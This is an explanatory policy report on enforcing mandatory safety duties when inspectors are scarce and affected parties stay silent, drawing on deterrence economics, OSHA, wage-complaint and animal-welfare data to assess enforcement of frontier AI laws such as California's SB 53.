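# Enforcing mandatory safety duties when regulators have few inspectors and affected parties cannot easily complain

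## How legal duties are enforced

Enforcement means checking whether companies and people comply with a legal duty, and making them comply when they do not. Legislatures give most of this work to regulators, which are public agencies that oversee an industry, such as banking, or guard against a harm, such as pollution. How well a regulator enforces a duty depends a good deal on how many inspectors it has relative to the number of companies it oversees. It also depends on whether the affected parties (the people, groups or animals that a rule protects) can tell that someone has broken the rule, and whether they report it.

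People affected by a breach can sometimes supply most of the evidence for it. Suppose an employer pays a warehouse worker for 40 hours in a week when she worked 46. She knows her hours and can show her payslip to a labour official. Now suppose the law requires a company to test each new AI model for the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and the company skips the test because it is short of time before a release. The test protects the general public, but the public has no comparable evidence of the breach, and even the model's users cannot tell from using it whether the test was done. Unless an employee reports the breach or the regulator checks, it may never be discovered.

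### Five steps from a rule to changed conduct

A statutory rule changes what a company does through five steps: duty, detection, investigation, sanction and correction. Each step needs a different mix of staff, information and legal authority, and a failure at any one can leave the company's conduct unchanged.

Writing the duty takes few people but a lot of knowledge about the industry. The drafters can choose a specific rule or a broad principle. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on how to regulate the most advanced AI systems, gives one example of a principle, which is that developers must reduce risks to an acceptable level. Such a principle is quick to write and hard to dodge on a technicality, but the regulator then needs staff who can judge whether each company's way of meeting it is good enough. The paper therefore pairs its principles with close oversight, perhaps by officials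 who work permanently in the developers' offices. A deadline is a highly specific rule and needs far less expertise to enforce. California's SB 53, a state law on the developers of the most capable AI models, gives them 15 days from discovery to report certain incidents, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. A clerk can check whether a report met that deadline, provided the clerk knows when the company discovered the incident.

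Detection means learning that a breach may have happened. A regulator can inspect on its own initiative (proactive inspection) or wait for someone outside to report a problem (complaint-led enforcement). Proactive inspection is more expensive. Van Loo (2019), in *Regulatory Monitors*, examined the nineteen large federal regulators in the United States and argued that inspectors and examiners administer the law at least as much as the lawyers and rule writers whom scholars usually study. These officials have the distinctive authority to collect nonpublic information from firms regularly, without suspecting wrongdoing. Police officers generally need probable cause or a warrant to enter a private space, but an Environmental Protection Agency inspector can enter a plant and take samples without any suspicion, so long as the visit is part of a neutral general plan of inspections. An agency without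 this kind of authority has to rely on what companies publish or submit and what other people report.

Investigators then have to prove what they suspect. Lawyers and technical specialists spend their time on this work, often starting with a request for information, a formal written demand for documents or answers. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early proposal for rules on advanced AI, says that a regulator may need powers to request information, conduct site investigations and require audits against established safety and risk-management frameworks. Investigators must also understand the documents they obtain. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, points out that even a supervisor with tens of staff cannot read everything a large company produces. The supervisor relies on the company to select and organise the material, and a company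 with something to hide can leave out the documents that would reveal it.

Sanctions penalise breaches, and they depend more on a regulator's legal authority than on its headcount. A regulator may be able to fine a company, publicise the case or bar the company from the market. Van Loo adds that an agency can informally sanction a company by inspecting it more often and more thoroughly, which burdens the company whatever the inspectors find, but this requires having inspectors to send. Statutes also leave gaps in their sanctions. SB 53 requires every developer of a frontier model to report incidents, but its civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, apply only to the larger developers. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for these penalties.

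The purpose of enforcement is to correct violations. A company can pay a fine and carry on as before, so a regulator needs the authority to order a change and the staff to check that the company made it. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, proposes powers to delay a model's release, to require modifications and, in extreme cases, to revoke a licence. Offshore drilling inspectors in the United States can already shut down a rig on the spot. The penalty section of SB 53 provides only for monetary penalties.

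Because the steps come in sequence, a shortage at an early step limits every later one. If, in a hypothetical case, inspectors notice one breach in twenty and can prove half of those, the detection probability (the chance that the regulator discovers and proves a given breach) is one in forty. The company will then pay nothing for thirty-nine breaches in forty, however large a fine the legislature sets.

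### Patrols and alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways the US Congress can detect violations by the agencies that carry out its laws. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of agency activity on its own initiative. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups spot violations and raise them. The paper answers the complaint that Congress neglects oversight by arguing that Congress mostly relies on fire alarms and has good reasons to. It follows that an apparent lack of direct monitoring does not prove a lack of control, as Bawn (1994) notes in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*.

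The appeal of relying on third parties to raise the alarm is that it costs the overseer little. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) describes this arrangement using a boss, a worker and a third party called the sentinel. The sentinel monitors the worker at its own expense, and the boss gets the warning for little or nothing. A worker who knows that sentinels are present may also behave better.

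McCubbins and Schwartz wrote about how a legislature oversees its agencies. Their scheme also fits an agency overseeing companies if the agency takes the legislature's role, the company takes the agency's, and employees, customers, neighbours and campaigners raise the alarm. Van Loo directly compares inspectors and examiners to police officers on patrol. The alarm comparison is weaker, because the 1984 argument relied on administrative procedures that give outside interests a way to find fault with a federal agency and tell Congress. Private companies are not subject to similar procedures, so their test results and internal memos stay private unless a law requires disclosure or someone leaks them.

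Even where sentinels exist, they can mislead the boss or fail to reach it. One problem is bias. Cameron and Gordon illustrate a model by the economist Canice Prendergast with students who complain about an unexpectedly low grade from a teaching assistant but never about an unexpectedly high one. A chatbot user who asks for dangerous instructions and gets them likewise has no complaint, and the person he might harm does not know that the conversation took place. A sentinel with extreme views may also raise the alarm so often that the boss stops listening.

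Alarms also need evidence that the recipient can easily check. In Cameron and Gordon's analysis of voters and politicians, an election challenger's warning can be very informative, but only if voters can verify it with almost no effort. Otherwise the incumbent calls the warning fake and many voters disregard it. An underpaid worker's payslip is that easy to check, but a rumour that a company cut a safety test short is not.

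Learning what an agency is doing also takes effort. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) addressed a dispute over whether legislators who delegate to expert agencies have in effect abdicated or whether oversight keeps the agencies in line. Bawn commented on a related model by the same two political scientists, in which one interest group learns the consequences of an agency's proposal without effort and another has to work to learn them. She read the difference as one between organised and unorganised interests, such as producers and consumers, or polluters and the people who breathe the pollution. If she is right, the group best informed about an agency's proposals will often be the industry it regulates, which will raise the alarm when a rule is too strict.

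SB 53 lets members of the public report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services through the same mechanism developers use. The office must review developers' reports, but reviewing the public's reports is optional.

### Few inspectors and silent parties

Regulators can face four situations, depending on whether they have enough inspectors to patrol and whether affected parties can easily raise alarms. The table's rows show how many inspectors there are relative to the companies they watch.

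| | Affected parties notice and complain | Affected parties cannot notice, or do not complain |
|---|---|---|
| Many inspectors | Wrong charges at a very large bank. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 staff for each of the eight largest bank holding companies, and customers can read their own statements. | A worn safety system at a nuclear power plant. The neighbours cannot see it, but resident inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keep offices at the plant. |
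| Few inspectors | Unpaid hours. Van Loo lists labour among the fields with "limited monitors", but a worker can compare her hours with her pay. | A skipped safety test on a new AI model. No inspector visits, and the public cannot tell. |

The columns classify breaches more than industries, because people may notice one kind of breach in an industry and miss another. A bank customer who would spot a wrong charge doesn't know whether the bank's risk models are sound, and a worker who checks every payslip may not know about the solvent in the air. "Notice and complain" also overstates how readily workers complain, since many who know their employer has underpaid them say nothing.

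In three of the cells, the regulator has plentiful inspectors, complaints from affected parties, or both. Plentiful inspectors can find breaches that nobody reports, and a few inspectors can use complaints to decide where to go. This report is about the remaining cell, where inspectors are few and affected parties are silent. There the regulator mostly depends on the documents a company publishes and on its self-reports, which cover the breaches and incidents it chooses or remembers to disclose. The company can therefore get by with symbolic compliance, which means having policies, documents and offices that signal obedience without changing its conduct.

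A shortage of inspectors need not be permanent, even where affected parties cannot easily complain. In 1906, Americans could not see inside meatpacking plants until Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* described the vermin, and Congress then sent in federal inspectors. Van Loo finds that the subprime mortgage crisis and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill also led to public outcry and then to new authority to monitor. In these cases, visible harm led to monitoring for hidden harm. An industry that has not yet had a disaster may therefore wait a long time for inspectors, which is worrying for a technology whose worst accidents might be very large.

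The size of the AI industry does not make a shortage of inspectors unavoidable either. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* counts between three and six US companies at the frontier. Supervising all of them with teams on the Federal Reserve's scale would take between 45 and 120 people. That is a small agency, although its staff would need skills for which the same companies pay very well. SB 53 creates no inspection programme. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly described the bill as "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency to ensure safety and is much narrower than SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

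### Frontier AI terms and laws

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The law identifies these companies mainly by computing power because it can be measured. SB 53 covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A *large* frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

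A safety evaluation is a structured test of whether a model has dangerous capabilities or tendencies and whether its safeguards work. An incident report is a developer's notice to a public authority that a harmful or dangerous event of a kind specified by law has occurred. SB 53 uses the term "critical safety incident" for such events, while the EU AI Act uses "serious incident" and defines it differently.

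Four laws matter in what follows:

- California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025) records.
- The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on AI, with additional duties for the providers of the most capable general-purpose models.
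- New York's RAISE Act, short for Responsible AI Safety and Education, is that state's law on frontier developers.
- Illinois's SB 315 is the Illinois measure on frontier developers.

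## Deterrence when inspections are rare

Whether a regulator has too few inspectors depends partly on what companies gain by breaking the rule and what they lose if they are caught. Economists usually start from a model of offending. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1968) applied this model to offences of every kind, from robbery to tax evasion. In the model, a person commits an offence if he expects to gain more from it than from spending the same time and money on something else. Offenders can therefore have the same motives as other people but face different costs and benefits.

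### Becker's condition

Take a company that earns Y before it pays for compliance, and suppose that complying with a rule costs C. If the company complies, it keeps Y − C. If it breaks the rule, there are two possible outcomes. With probability p, the regulator discovers and proves the breach and the company pays a penalty F, which leaves it with Y − F. With probability 1 − p, the company keeps all of Y. On average, breaking the rule leaves it with

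p(Y − F) + (1 − p)Y = Y − pF.

Complying is at least as profitable as breaking the rule when Y − C is no smaller than Y − pF, which simplifies to

C ≤ pF.

The product pF is the expected penalty. Becker's own formula has the same two outcomes but measures them in utility (roughly, satisfaction) instead of money, so it also covers people who dislike or enjoy risk. Heyes (1998), in a review of environmental enforcement, gives the money version, which holds for a profit-maximising firm that is neutral about risk. Such a firm treats a 1% chance of losing $100 million as equal to a certain loss of $1 million. Heyes adds that compliance costs some firms more than others, so firms that can comply cheaply will do so and the rest will risk a fine.

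Since only the product pF matters to a risk-neutral company, a legislature can make up for a low probability of punishment (p) with a high fine (F). A 1% chance of a $100 million fine deters as well as a 10% chance of a $10 million fine. It is also cheaper for the state, because inspectors and courts cost public money, while a fine only moves money from the offender to the public. Becker concluded that if offenders are risk-neutral, society does best by pushing p arbitrarily close to zero and raising the punishment to match. If he is right, a regulator with almost no inspectors could still deter companies with enormous fines.

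Higher fines can make up for rare inspections only to a point, because most statutes cap fines and no company can pay more than it owns. Becker also cited research on seven major felonies in which the number of offences usually depended more on the probability of conviction than on the size of the punishment. In his model, this means the offenders liked risk. It could also mean that people respond weakly to remote penalties. Company managers may do the same, particularly if they expect to have changed jobs by the time a case ends.

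### Other costs of being caught

A fine is only one of the things a company can lose. A court may order it to stop selling a product or to run the test it skipped. Customers, investors and staff may leave, and people whom the breach injured may sue. These losses do not all arise with the same probability, so a fuller condition gives each its own:

C ≤ p(F + O) + qR + hL.

O is the cost of obeying a court order, which the company bears only if the regulator proves its case. R is the reputational loss, and q is the probability that the public learns of the breach. L is the compensation the company would owe, and h is the probability that the breach causes harm that the victims can trace to the company and prove in court.

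The probability q can be higher than p, because a leaked memo may embarrass a company without proving a legal violation, or lower, if the regulator settles the case in private. Liability (L) does not fully solve the problem for very dangerous products, because the damages can exceed what a company is able to pay. A company worth $500 billion cannot pay for $5 trillion of harm, so it has little financial reason to worry about the excess.

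The extra terms also add less deterrence than they seem to when affected parties are silent. If a company skips a safety test and no one outside finds out, p and q are both low. If someone later uses the untested model to hurt people, the victims may not connect their injury to the skipped test, which makes h low too.

### Inspections at OSHA

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US agency for workplace safety, shows how low p can fall. The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, publishes an annual report on the agency called *Death on the Job*. The 2026 edition came out on 27 April and used government enforcement data for fiscal year 2025, according to Safety+Health's *AFL-CIO and OSHA Commemorate Workers Memorial Day* (2026). O’Brien, in *55 Years After OSHA Opened Its Doors, Trump Administration Attacks Workers’ Rights*, summarises its findings:

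- OSHA has 5.0 inspectors for every million workers, or one for every 200,000, which is the lowest ratio in at least 45 years.
- At the current rate, inspectors would need 191 years to visit each workplace once.
- The agency's budget comes to $3.85 per worker.

A union federation has an interest in showing that OSHA is short of staff, but the agency's head, David Keeling, seems to agree. Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s Workplace Safety Chief Calls New Inspectors Top Priority* (2026) reports that he wants to start filling 180 vacant inspector posts. OSHA lost more than 180 federal inspectors between September 2024 and September 2025.

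The penalties are small too. The maximum is $16,550 for a serious violation and $165,514 for a wilful or repeated one (Johnson, 2026, *OSHA Penalties Won't Increase in 2026*). After settlements, employers pay an average of $4,678 for a serious violation under federal OSHA and $2,720 under state-run programmes. Congress tied the maximums to inflation, but they did not rise in 2026. The increase depended on the consumer price figure for October 2025, which the government never issued because it had shut down that month.

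These figures give a rough value for pF. One visit in 191 years is a probability of about 0.5% a year, so at the average fine of $4,678, the expected penalty for leaving a serious hazard in place for a year is about $24. At the maximum fine, it is $87. If fixing the hazard cost $1,000 a year, the average fine would make the repair worthwhile only if the employer expected a visit about once every five years, which is about forty times the current rate.

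The odds of inspection vary a lot between employers because OSHA sends inspectors to dangerous industries and to places where someone has died or complained. A roofing contractor should expect a visit much sooner than an accountant. An inspector who visits may also miss the hazard. The $24 is therefore only an estimate of what an average employer risks when nobody is hurt or complains.

Enforcement also seems to have weakened recently. According to Insurance Journal's *Senators Sound Alarm After New Data Shows Fewer OSHA Inspections, Fines* (2026), OSHA imposed $94 million in penalties in nine months, 47% less than in comparable periods over the past 17 years. The senators who released the data warned that employers may be less likely to follow safety standards if they don't expect large fines.

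A small team could visit every frontier AI developer each year, but without such visits, a developer that violates its safety duties may be no more likely to be caught than an average employer that does so.

### A hypothetical skipped test

Suppose a frontier developer has a turnover of $40 billion a year and can save $20 million by skipping a legally required safety test. Suppose also, for now, that a fine is the only thing it can lose.

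A fine capped at $1 million, the amount SB 53 sets for a single violation, cannot deter the company, however many inspectors the regulator has. Even if the regulator were certain to catch it (p = 1), the company would pay $1 million to save $20 million.

Suppose the cap is 3% of turnover, the EU AI Act's ceiling for providers of general-purpose models. F can then be as high as $1.2 billion, and the break-even probability is $20 million divided by $1.2 billion, or about 1.7%. The test would be worth running if the regulator caught and proved one such breach in sixty.

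That result assumes the regulator imposes the maximum fine, which regulators seldom do. OSHA's average federal penalty for a serious violation is about 28% of the legal maximum. The table shows how the break-even probability changes as the fine shrinks.

| Fine the company expects if caught | Amount | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million cap | $1 million | None is high enough |
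| 3% of turnover, the full maximum | $1.2 billion | 1.7% |
| 28% of that maximum | $339 million | 5.9% |
| 5% of that maximum | $60 million | 33% |
| 1% of that maximum | $12 million | None is high enough |

The example leaves out several factors, including some that make the company more likely to comply. A regulator may be able to count one course of conduct as many violations, and twenty violations at $1 million each would make the total fine $20 million. The test may also benefit the company, since it could reveal a fault that would be expensive to fix after release. And the company could face the court orders, lost customers and lawsuits described above.

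The example probably also understates what a company gains by skipping a test, because tests take time as well as money. If the new model would bring in a tenth of the company's turnover, each week of delay would cost about $77 million in sales. A test that cost $20 million and delayed the release by a week would cost $97 million in all, raising the break-even probability at the maximum fine from 1.7% to 8.1%. A company in a close race with a rival might value the week at much more than the lost sales.

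Finally, a company has some control over p, the probability that it is caught. A company that plans to break a rule can keep the decision out of its written records, or describe a shortened test in terms that make it sound complete. The larger the fine it faces, the more it can justify spending to hide the breach.

### The Harrington paradox

The main objection to this model is that firms seem to comply more often than it predicts. *Regulatory Dealing* describes this pattern at the US Environmental Protection Agency, which rarely pursued the violations it observed. When it did pursue a violator, the expected penalty was small compared with the cost of compliance, yet firms still complied a significant portion of the time. Economists call this the Harrington paradox, after Winston Harrington, who offered an explanation in 1988.

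In Harrington's model, a firm's record affects how closely the regulator watches it later. The regulator sorts firms into a relaxed group, which it inspects rarely and punishes lightly, and a watched group, which it inspects often and punishes more heavily. A firm caught breaking the rule in the relaxed group moves to the watched group, and it can return by passing inspections. A firm that breaks the rule therefore risks harsher treatment later as well as an immediate fine.

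In a hypothetical case, compliance costs a firm $100,000 a month, and the law caps the fine at $100,000. A firm in the relaxed group has a 10% chance of an inspection each month. An inspector who finds a breach issues a warning and moves the firm to the watched group, where the monthly chance of an inspection is 50%. A watched firm found in breach pays the full $100,000 and stays in that group, while one found complying returns to the relaxed group.

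A firm that thought only one month ahead would never comply. Even in the watched group its expected fine is $50,000, half the cost of compliance. A firm that thinks further ahead has three main options:

- **Always comply.** This costs $100,000 a month.
- **Never comply.** Sooner or later an inspector catches the firm, and from then on it stays in the watched group and pays an average of $50,000 a month in fines.
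- **Comply only in the watched group.** The firm spends ten months on average in the relaxed group at no cost, and then two months in the watched group at $100,000 each. Over the twelve months this comes to about $16,700 a month.

The third option is the cheapest, so the firm complies for one month in six, even though the expected fine is always lower than the cost of compliance. The regulator never collects a fine. If the regulator spread the same number of inspections evenly over time, averaging one every six months, the expected fine would be about $16,700 a month and the firm would never comply.

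In this version, though, the firm still breaks the rule most of the time. The regulator could keep firms in the watched group for longer, but for no more than half the time. Beyond that, complying would cost a firm more than $50,000 a month on average, and it would do better to always break the rule and pay the fines.

Higher compliance is possible if close supervision burdens even firms that obey. Gray and Shadbegian (2005) explain that, in theory, firms invest more in compliance than the expected penalty alone would justify, because enforcement is costly to face and they want the regulator to put them in the relaxed group from the start. Suppose that being in the watched group costs a firm an extra $120,000 a month in staff time and delays, and that a complying firm needs ten months on average to get out. A breach in the relaxed group then saves $100,000 but carries a 10% chance of being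 moved to the watched group and losing $1.2 million. The expected loss is $120,000, so the firm now complies in the relaxed group too.

Harrington's theory has had mixed results. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) moved laboratory participants between two groups with different inspection rates and fines. Compliance did not change as sharply as Harrington's model predicts, but assuming that people make imperfect decisions could account for the difference. *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Raymond, 1999) shows that Harrington's results do not necessarily hold without his assumptions that all firms are identical and that the regulator knows their compliance costs. This matters for AI because a regulator is unlikely to know how much a week's delay would cost a particular developer.

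The threat of closer supervision could still work well on a frontier developer, because delay is so expensive for it. In the earlier example, a company saves $20 million by skipping a test. If being caught meant two years of reviews that delayed each release by a week, the company would lose $462 million, assuming three releases a year and $77 million lost per delay. Even with a fine of only $1 million, the break-even probability of being caught would be about 4.3%. However, SB 53 gives the regulator neither the authority to impose such reviews nor the staff to carry them out, so California has no watched group to put a developer in.

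### Other explanations for compliance

*Regulatory Dealing* suggests another explanation besides Harrington's: an agency may tolerate violations in some contexts in exchange for more compliance in others. An AI regulator could make such a bargain, for example by overlooking late paperwork from a developer that ran all its tests. It would need to be able to check the tests, because otherwise it would be excusing violations in return for an unverified promise.

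Nyborg and Telle (2006), in *Firms’ Compliance to Environmental Regulation*, doubted that there was much of a paradox to explain, even though Norway seemed to fit the pattern. The authorities there inspected firms less than once a year and seldom fined the violators they found, yet serious violations were relatively rare. When Nyborg and Telle separated minor violations from serious ones, they found that the authorities enforced the minor rules laxly and that firms often broke them. Serious violations were less common, and firms that committed them faced a credible threat of harsh punishment. This is roughly what Becker's condition predicts, although the finding may apply only to Norway.

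If frontier developers behave like Norwegian firms, they will take important duties seriously only where the threat of a penalty is credible. A penalty capped at $1 million is a weak threat to a company with billions in revenue, however serious the violation.

Measurement error may also explain some of the paradox. Heyes warns that true compliance rates are probably lower than official ones. If 60 firms in 100 comply and the authorities detect only a quarter of the 40 breaches, official figures will show 90% compliance. The error is largest where detection is poorest, which is also where high compliance looks most surprising. Official figures also depend on what inspectors choose to check. Telle notes in *The threat of regulatory environmental inspection* that Norwegian inspectors monitored both emission caps and institutional requirements but seemed to emphasise the latter. A firm could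 have its procedures in order and still exceed its emission cap.

This explanation fits AI developers well, because they supply most of the information about their own compliance. If every developer reports running the required tests, this could mean that they all did or that nobody has checked.

People also obey rules because they think they should. Becker's model allows for this by including a person's willingness to commit an illegal act among the influences on the number of offences. Such norms could well hold at an AI developer. Many of the researchers worry about the risks of their own work, and some developers tested their models for dangerous capabilities before any statute required it. But a norm is easier to follow when a test takes two days and there is no hurry than when a rival is about to release a better model. The managers who decide the release date also may not share the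 researchers' views.

Reputation may be a stronger motive to comply than fines for a company that sells to banks, hospitals and governments, since these customers have a lot to lose from an unsafe product and can often switch to another supplier. But customers can only react to breaches they hear about, so a developer that expects a skipped test to stay secret has little reason to fear for its reputation.

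## Why the people a rule protects do not complain

Agencies with few inspectors often rely heavily on complaints. Weil (2010) reports in *Improving Workplace Conditions through Strategic Enforcement* that complaints prompted 76% of the 2008 investigations by the Wage and Hour Division, the US agency for minimum wage and overtime law. But most workers harmed by a violation never report it to a regulator, and Weil adds that workers in the industries with the most violations are often the most reluctant to complain.

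### Naming, blaming and claiming

*The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) describes three steps that lead from an injury to a complaint. The injured person must realise that something has harmed her (naming), hold someone responsible (blaming) and ask that person or organisation for a remedy (claiming). One example is asbestosis, a lung disease. Workers who installed insulation in shipyards used to take it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years. Asbestosis became an acknowledged disease, and a reason to claim compensation, only when they began to see their breathlessness as a problem. A sick worker then had to blame his employer or the insulation manufacturer and ask for a remedy.

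People can drop out at any of these stages. Someone who lives downwind of a nuclear test site may have cancer without knowing it, and those responsible for the radiation may hide the information that would alert her. If she knows she is ill, she may blame smoking or bad luck. If she suspects the tests, she may tell her family and friends but not complain to the government.

Felstiner and colleagues argued that most of these losses happen early, before anyone makes a claim. Their paper is mainly a framework, and they admitted that naming is hard to measure. Asking shipyard workers about their breathing, for example, may lead some of them to realise that they are ill. If most people do drop out early, making it easier to complain will not help most of them. Small claims courts, waived court fees and regulators' telephone hotlines help only people who already know that they have a grievance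 and whom to blame for it.

The stages do not always happen in order. A worker who consults a lawyer about a mistake in her pay may come away thinking that her employer cheated her on purpose. Hammerslev's review, *The dynamic and iterative pre-dispute phases*, drew on 572 articles that use or cite the framework and found that whether a problem becomes a legal dispute depends a lot on the institutions, politics and culture around the injured person, and on the other people who become involved.

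### Underpaid workers

Even underpaid workers, who can prove a breach from their payslips, seldom complain. Drawing on his 2007 work with Amanda Pyles, Weil reports about 130 overtime violations for every complaint and calls the estimate conservative. Such an estimate needs a count of violations that does not depend on complaints. To compare industries, Weil uses the Current Population Survey, a government household survey, and the Wage and Hour Division's case records.

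The ratio is not an employer's chance of being caught, because a single complaint can lead an investigator to check the pay of everyone at a workplace, and the Division also starts some investigations itself. Still, it gives a rough idea of how large penalties would have to be to deter underpayment if the Division relied on complaints alone. An employer that saved $1,000 by underpaying its workers would need to face a penalty of about $130,000. In practice, many employers paid no penalty even when they were caught again. In 2007, the Division imposed civil penalties in 55% of the reinvestigations that found violations.

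A more recent study, *Labor Standards Compliance and Worker Complaints* (Weil, Costa and Schneider, 2026), surveyed workers in shops and food service. It asked them directly about violations, so its results also cover employers that no inspector has visited. Violations affected 38% of the workers. Of those affected, only 26.5% complained, mostly to management, and 1.4% went to a state or federal agency. For every 1,000 workers, that is 380 who experienced a violation, about 100 who complained to anyone and about five who told the government.

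That is one report to an agency for every 70 or so affected workers. It is not directly comparable with the figure of 130, because the newer survey covers only two industries, includes violations other than unpaid overtime and counts reports to state agencies. Both figures still suggest that a regulator hears from a very small share of the workers whom employers underpay. Some who complain to a manager may get their money, but a manager who corrects one worker's pay has no reason to tell the regulator about everyone else's.

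These workers mostly drop out at the claiming stage, and Weil and colleagues attribute this to fear of retaliation. More than 22% of American workers also say they would not report unsafe conditions because their employer might retaliate, according to The Regulatory Review.

Unions seem to help a great deal. In the survey, unionised workers were eight times as likely as other workers to complain to the government. A union can explain the law to its members and defend them if a manager tries to punish them. But unions may not cause the whole difference, because workers who are willing to confront their employer may also be more likely to form a union.

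### Complaints from the wrong places

Even a small number of complaints could be useful if they led inspectors to the worst employers. *Exploring the Complaints and Compliance Gap under U.S. Workplace Policies* tests whether they do, for both wage and safety law, by comparing each industry's complaint rate with its compliance. Complaint rates varied a lot between industries, but differences in compliance explained relatively little of the variation. Weil suggests that immigration status, ignorance of the law and fear of losing a job also affect who complains.

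An agency that relies on complaints may therefore send its investigators to the wrong places. Suppose 10,000 underpaid hotel cleaners make 20 complaints, while 2,000 underpaid office workers make 80. If the agency investigates every complaint, four-fifths of its visits will go to the industry with one-sixth of the underpaid workers. It may also conclude from its records that offices are worse employers than hotels.

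Weil proposes that agencies avoid this by comparing each industry's complaints with an estimate of its violations that doesn't rely on complaints. Investigators could then respond more thoroughly to a complaint from an industry where violations are common and complaints are rare, perhaps by examining the whole workplace instead of one worker's pay. For wages, the estimate can come from a household survey, because workers can report their hours and earnings to an interviewer even if they are afraid to report their employer.

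### Small losses and large groups

People may also stay silent because each of them has lost too little to make complaining worthwhile. As the economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), when someone defends the common interest of a large group, every member benefits, including those who did nothing to help, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. A small group can organise more easily if each member has a lot at stake.

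Suppose a company overcharges ten million customers by $3 each. It gains the $30 million they lose, which is enough to pay a team of lawyers to defend the overcharge. A customer who spends an hour on a complaint can expect to recover only $3, so no customer has a good enough reason to act alone.

Workplace safety has a similar problem. A worker who reports a broken ventilation system risks her job, while everyone in the building gets cleaner air. In a National Bureau of Economic Research chapter, Weil argues that workers need an agent that can overcome each worker's temptation to leave the effort to others and reduce the burdens and risks she faces in using her rights, including the risk that her employer will discriminate against her for it.

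### Animals and the regulators who protect them

Animals cannot complain, so someone else has to notice and report any breach of the laws that protect them. In the United States, the Animal Welfare Act sets minimum standards of care for dogs bred for sale, animals in zoos and many animals used in research. The Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), enforces it.

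APHIS is short of staff, but it inspects far more often than OSHA does. It had 115 inspectors and inspection supervisors in March 2025, down from 130 in the previous fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight and Enforcement of the Animal Welfare Act* (2025). The CM Law Library Blog's *U.S. APHIS Inspector Shortage Threatens Animal Welfare Act Oversight* gives 77, apparently excluding supervisors. In fiscal year 2024, APHIS oversaw about 17,500 licensed or registered businesses and institutions and carried out about 9,700 inspections. Faunalytics' *Trends In Animal Welfare Act Enforcement In The United States* puts this at roughly one inspection for every 1.8 of them, down from one for every 1.5 in 2021.

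Even with these more frequent inspections, some breeders keep breaking the rules. The USDA Office of Inspector General's *Animal Care Program Oversight of Dog Breeder Inspections* (2025) describes visits that auditors and APHIS inspectors made together to breeders with earlier violations. The inspectors found at least one violation at 80% of these breeders. Some dogs had no water or had untreated eye and dental disease, and some enclosures were full of faeces and flies.

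The auditors chose breeders partly because of their past violations, so the 80% does not describe the industry as a whole. The USDA, however, says that compliance among dog breeders rose from 67% in 2015 to over 92% in 2025, according to FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Multi-agency federal effort cracking down on abusive dog breeders and dogfighting rings*. Both figures could be right, since most breeders may comply while a minority repeatedly does not.

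The official rate may also be too high because inspectors miss problems. In 57% of the routine inspections that the auditors watched, inspectors left out at least one important check, such as looking at every enclosure or handling enough of the dogs. At one site, two inspectors did not notice that the dogs had no water. When the auditors pointed this out, both agreed that the rules required water, but only one included the problem in the final report. Dogs cannot tell an inspector what he has missed, as a worker could, and auditors are not normally there to do it for them.

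Neighbours, customers and campaigners can complain on a dog's behalf. The auditors also reviewed files for a sample of breeders and found complaints about 27% of the breeders. APHIS closed 69% of these complaints late. Its deadline was 30 days until April 2023 and 45 days after that. Officials said they were short of staff and generally gave complaints lower priority than other work, although they investigated all of them and put urgent ones first. APHIS has since agreed to track open complaints more closely and reassess their priority.

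Breeders whom APHIS catches now have little to fear from fines. In fiscal year 2024, it negotiated settlements worth $461,675 under the Animal Welfare Act and obtained orders for another $606,583 in civil penalties. In fiscal year 2025, according to APHIS's *Enforcement Summaries*, it obtained orders for only $5,500. All the settlement money it collected that year came from its other programmes, so total penalties under the Act fell by more than 99%. Official warnings roughly doubled over the same period, from 134 to 275, but APHIS does not regard a warning as a penalty or an enforcement action.

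The Animal Welfare Institute, a campaign group, blames the decline in fines on *SEC v. Jarkesy*, a 2024 Supreme Court ruling that requires jury trials in some cases where agencies seek fines. The group counted 63 fines between April 2023 and June 2024 and only five since, according to Courthouse News. APHIS also lost staff during this period, but a staff shortage alone would probably have reduced warnings too. Warnings rose, which fits the group's explanation better. When APHIS issues a warning without a fine, it can conclude that a breeder has broken the rules and still leave the breeder with no financial reason to change.

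Campaigners cannot easily take over enforcement through the courts. The Animal Welfare Act does not let private citizens sue violators, and anyone who sues in federal court must show an injury of their own. In *Animal Legal Defense Fund v. Glickman* (1998), a regular zoo visitor met this test because its primates' living conditions distressed him. Few people can regularly visit a laboratory or a breeder's shed. In 2022, two animal protection organisations sued the USDA instead, claiming it no longer fully inspected accredited research facilities each year as the law requires. The USDA answered that it carries out focused inspections at these facilities. A court dismissed the case, and by May 2025 the organisations were appealing.

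### Farms in the United Kingdom

British farm animals depend on a regulator that visits much less often. The best figures come from a campaigning charity, the Animal Law Foundation, which collected them from local councils and government agencies through freedom of information requests. Its report *The Enforcement Problem* found that 7,617 of the country's 301,635 farms had at least one welfare inspection in 2023, which is about 2.5%, or one visit per farm every 40 years. The share fell to 2.2% in 2024, according to Webb (2025), in *Report demands animal law enforcement reform*.

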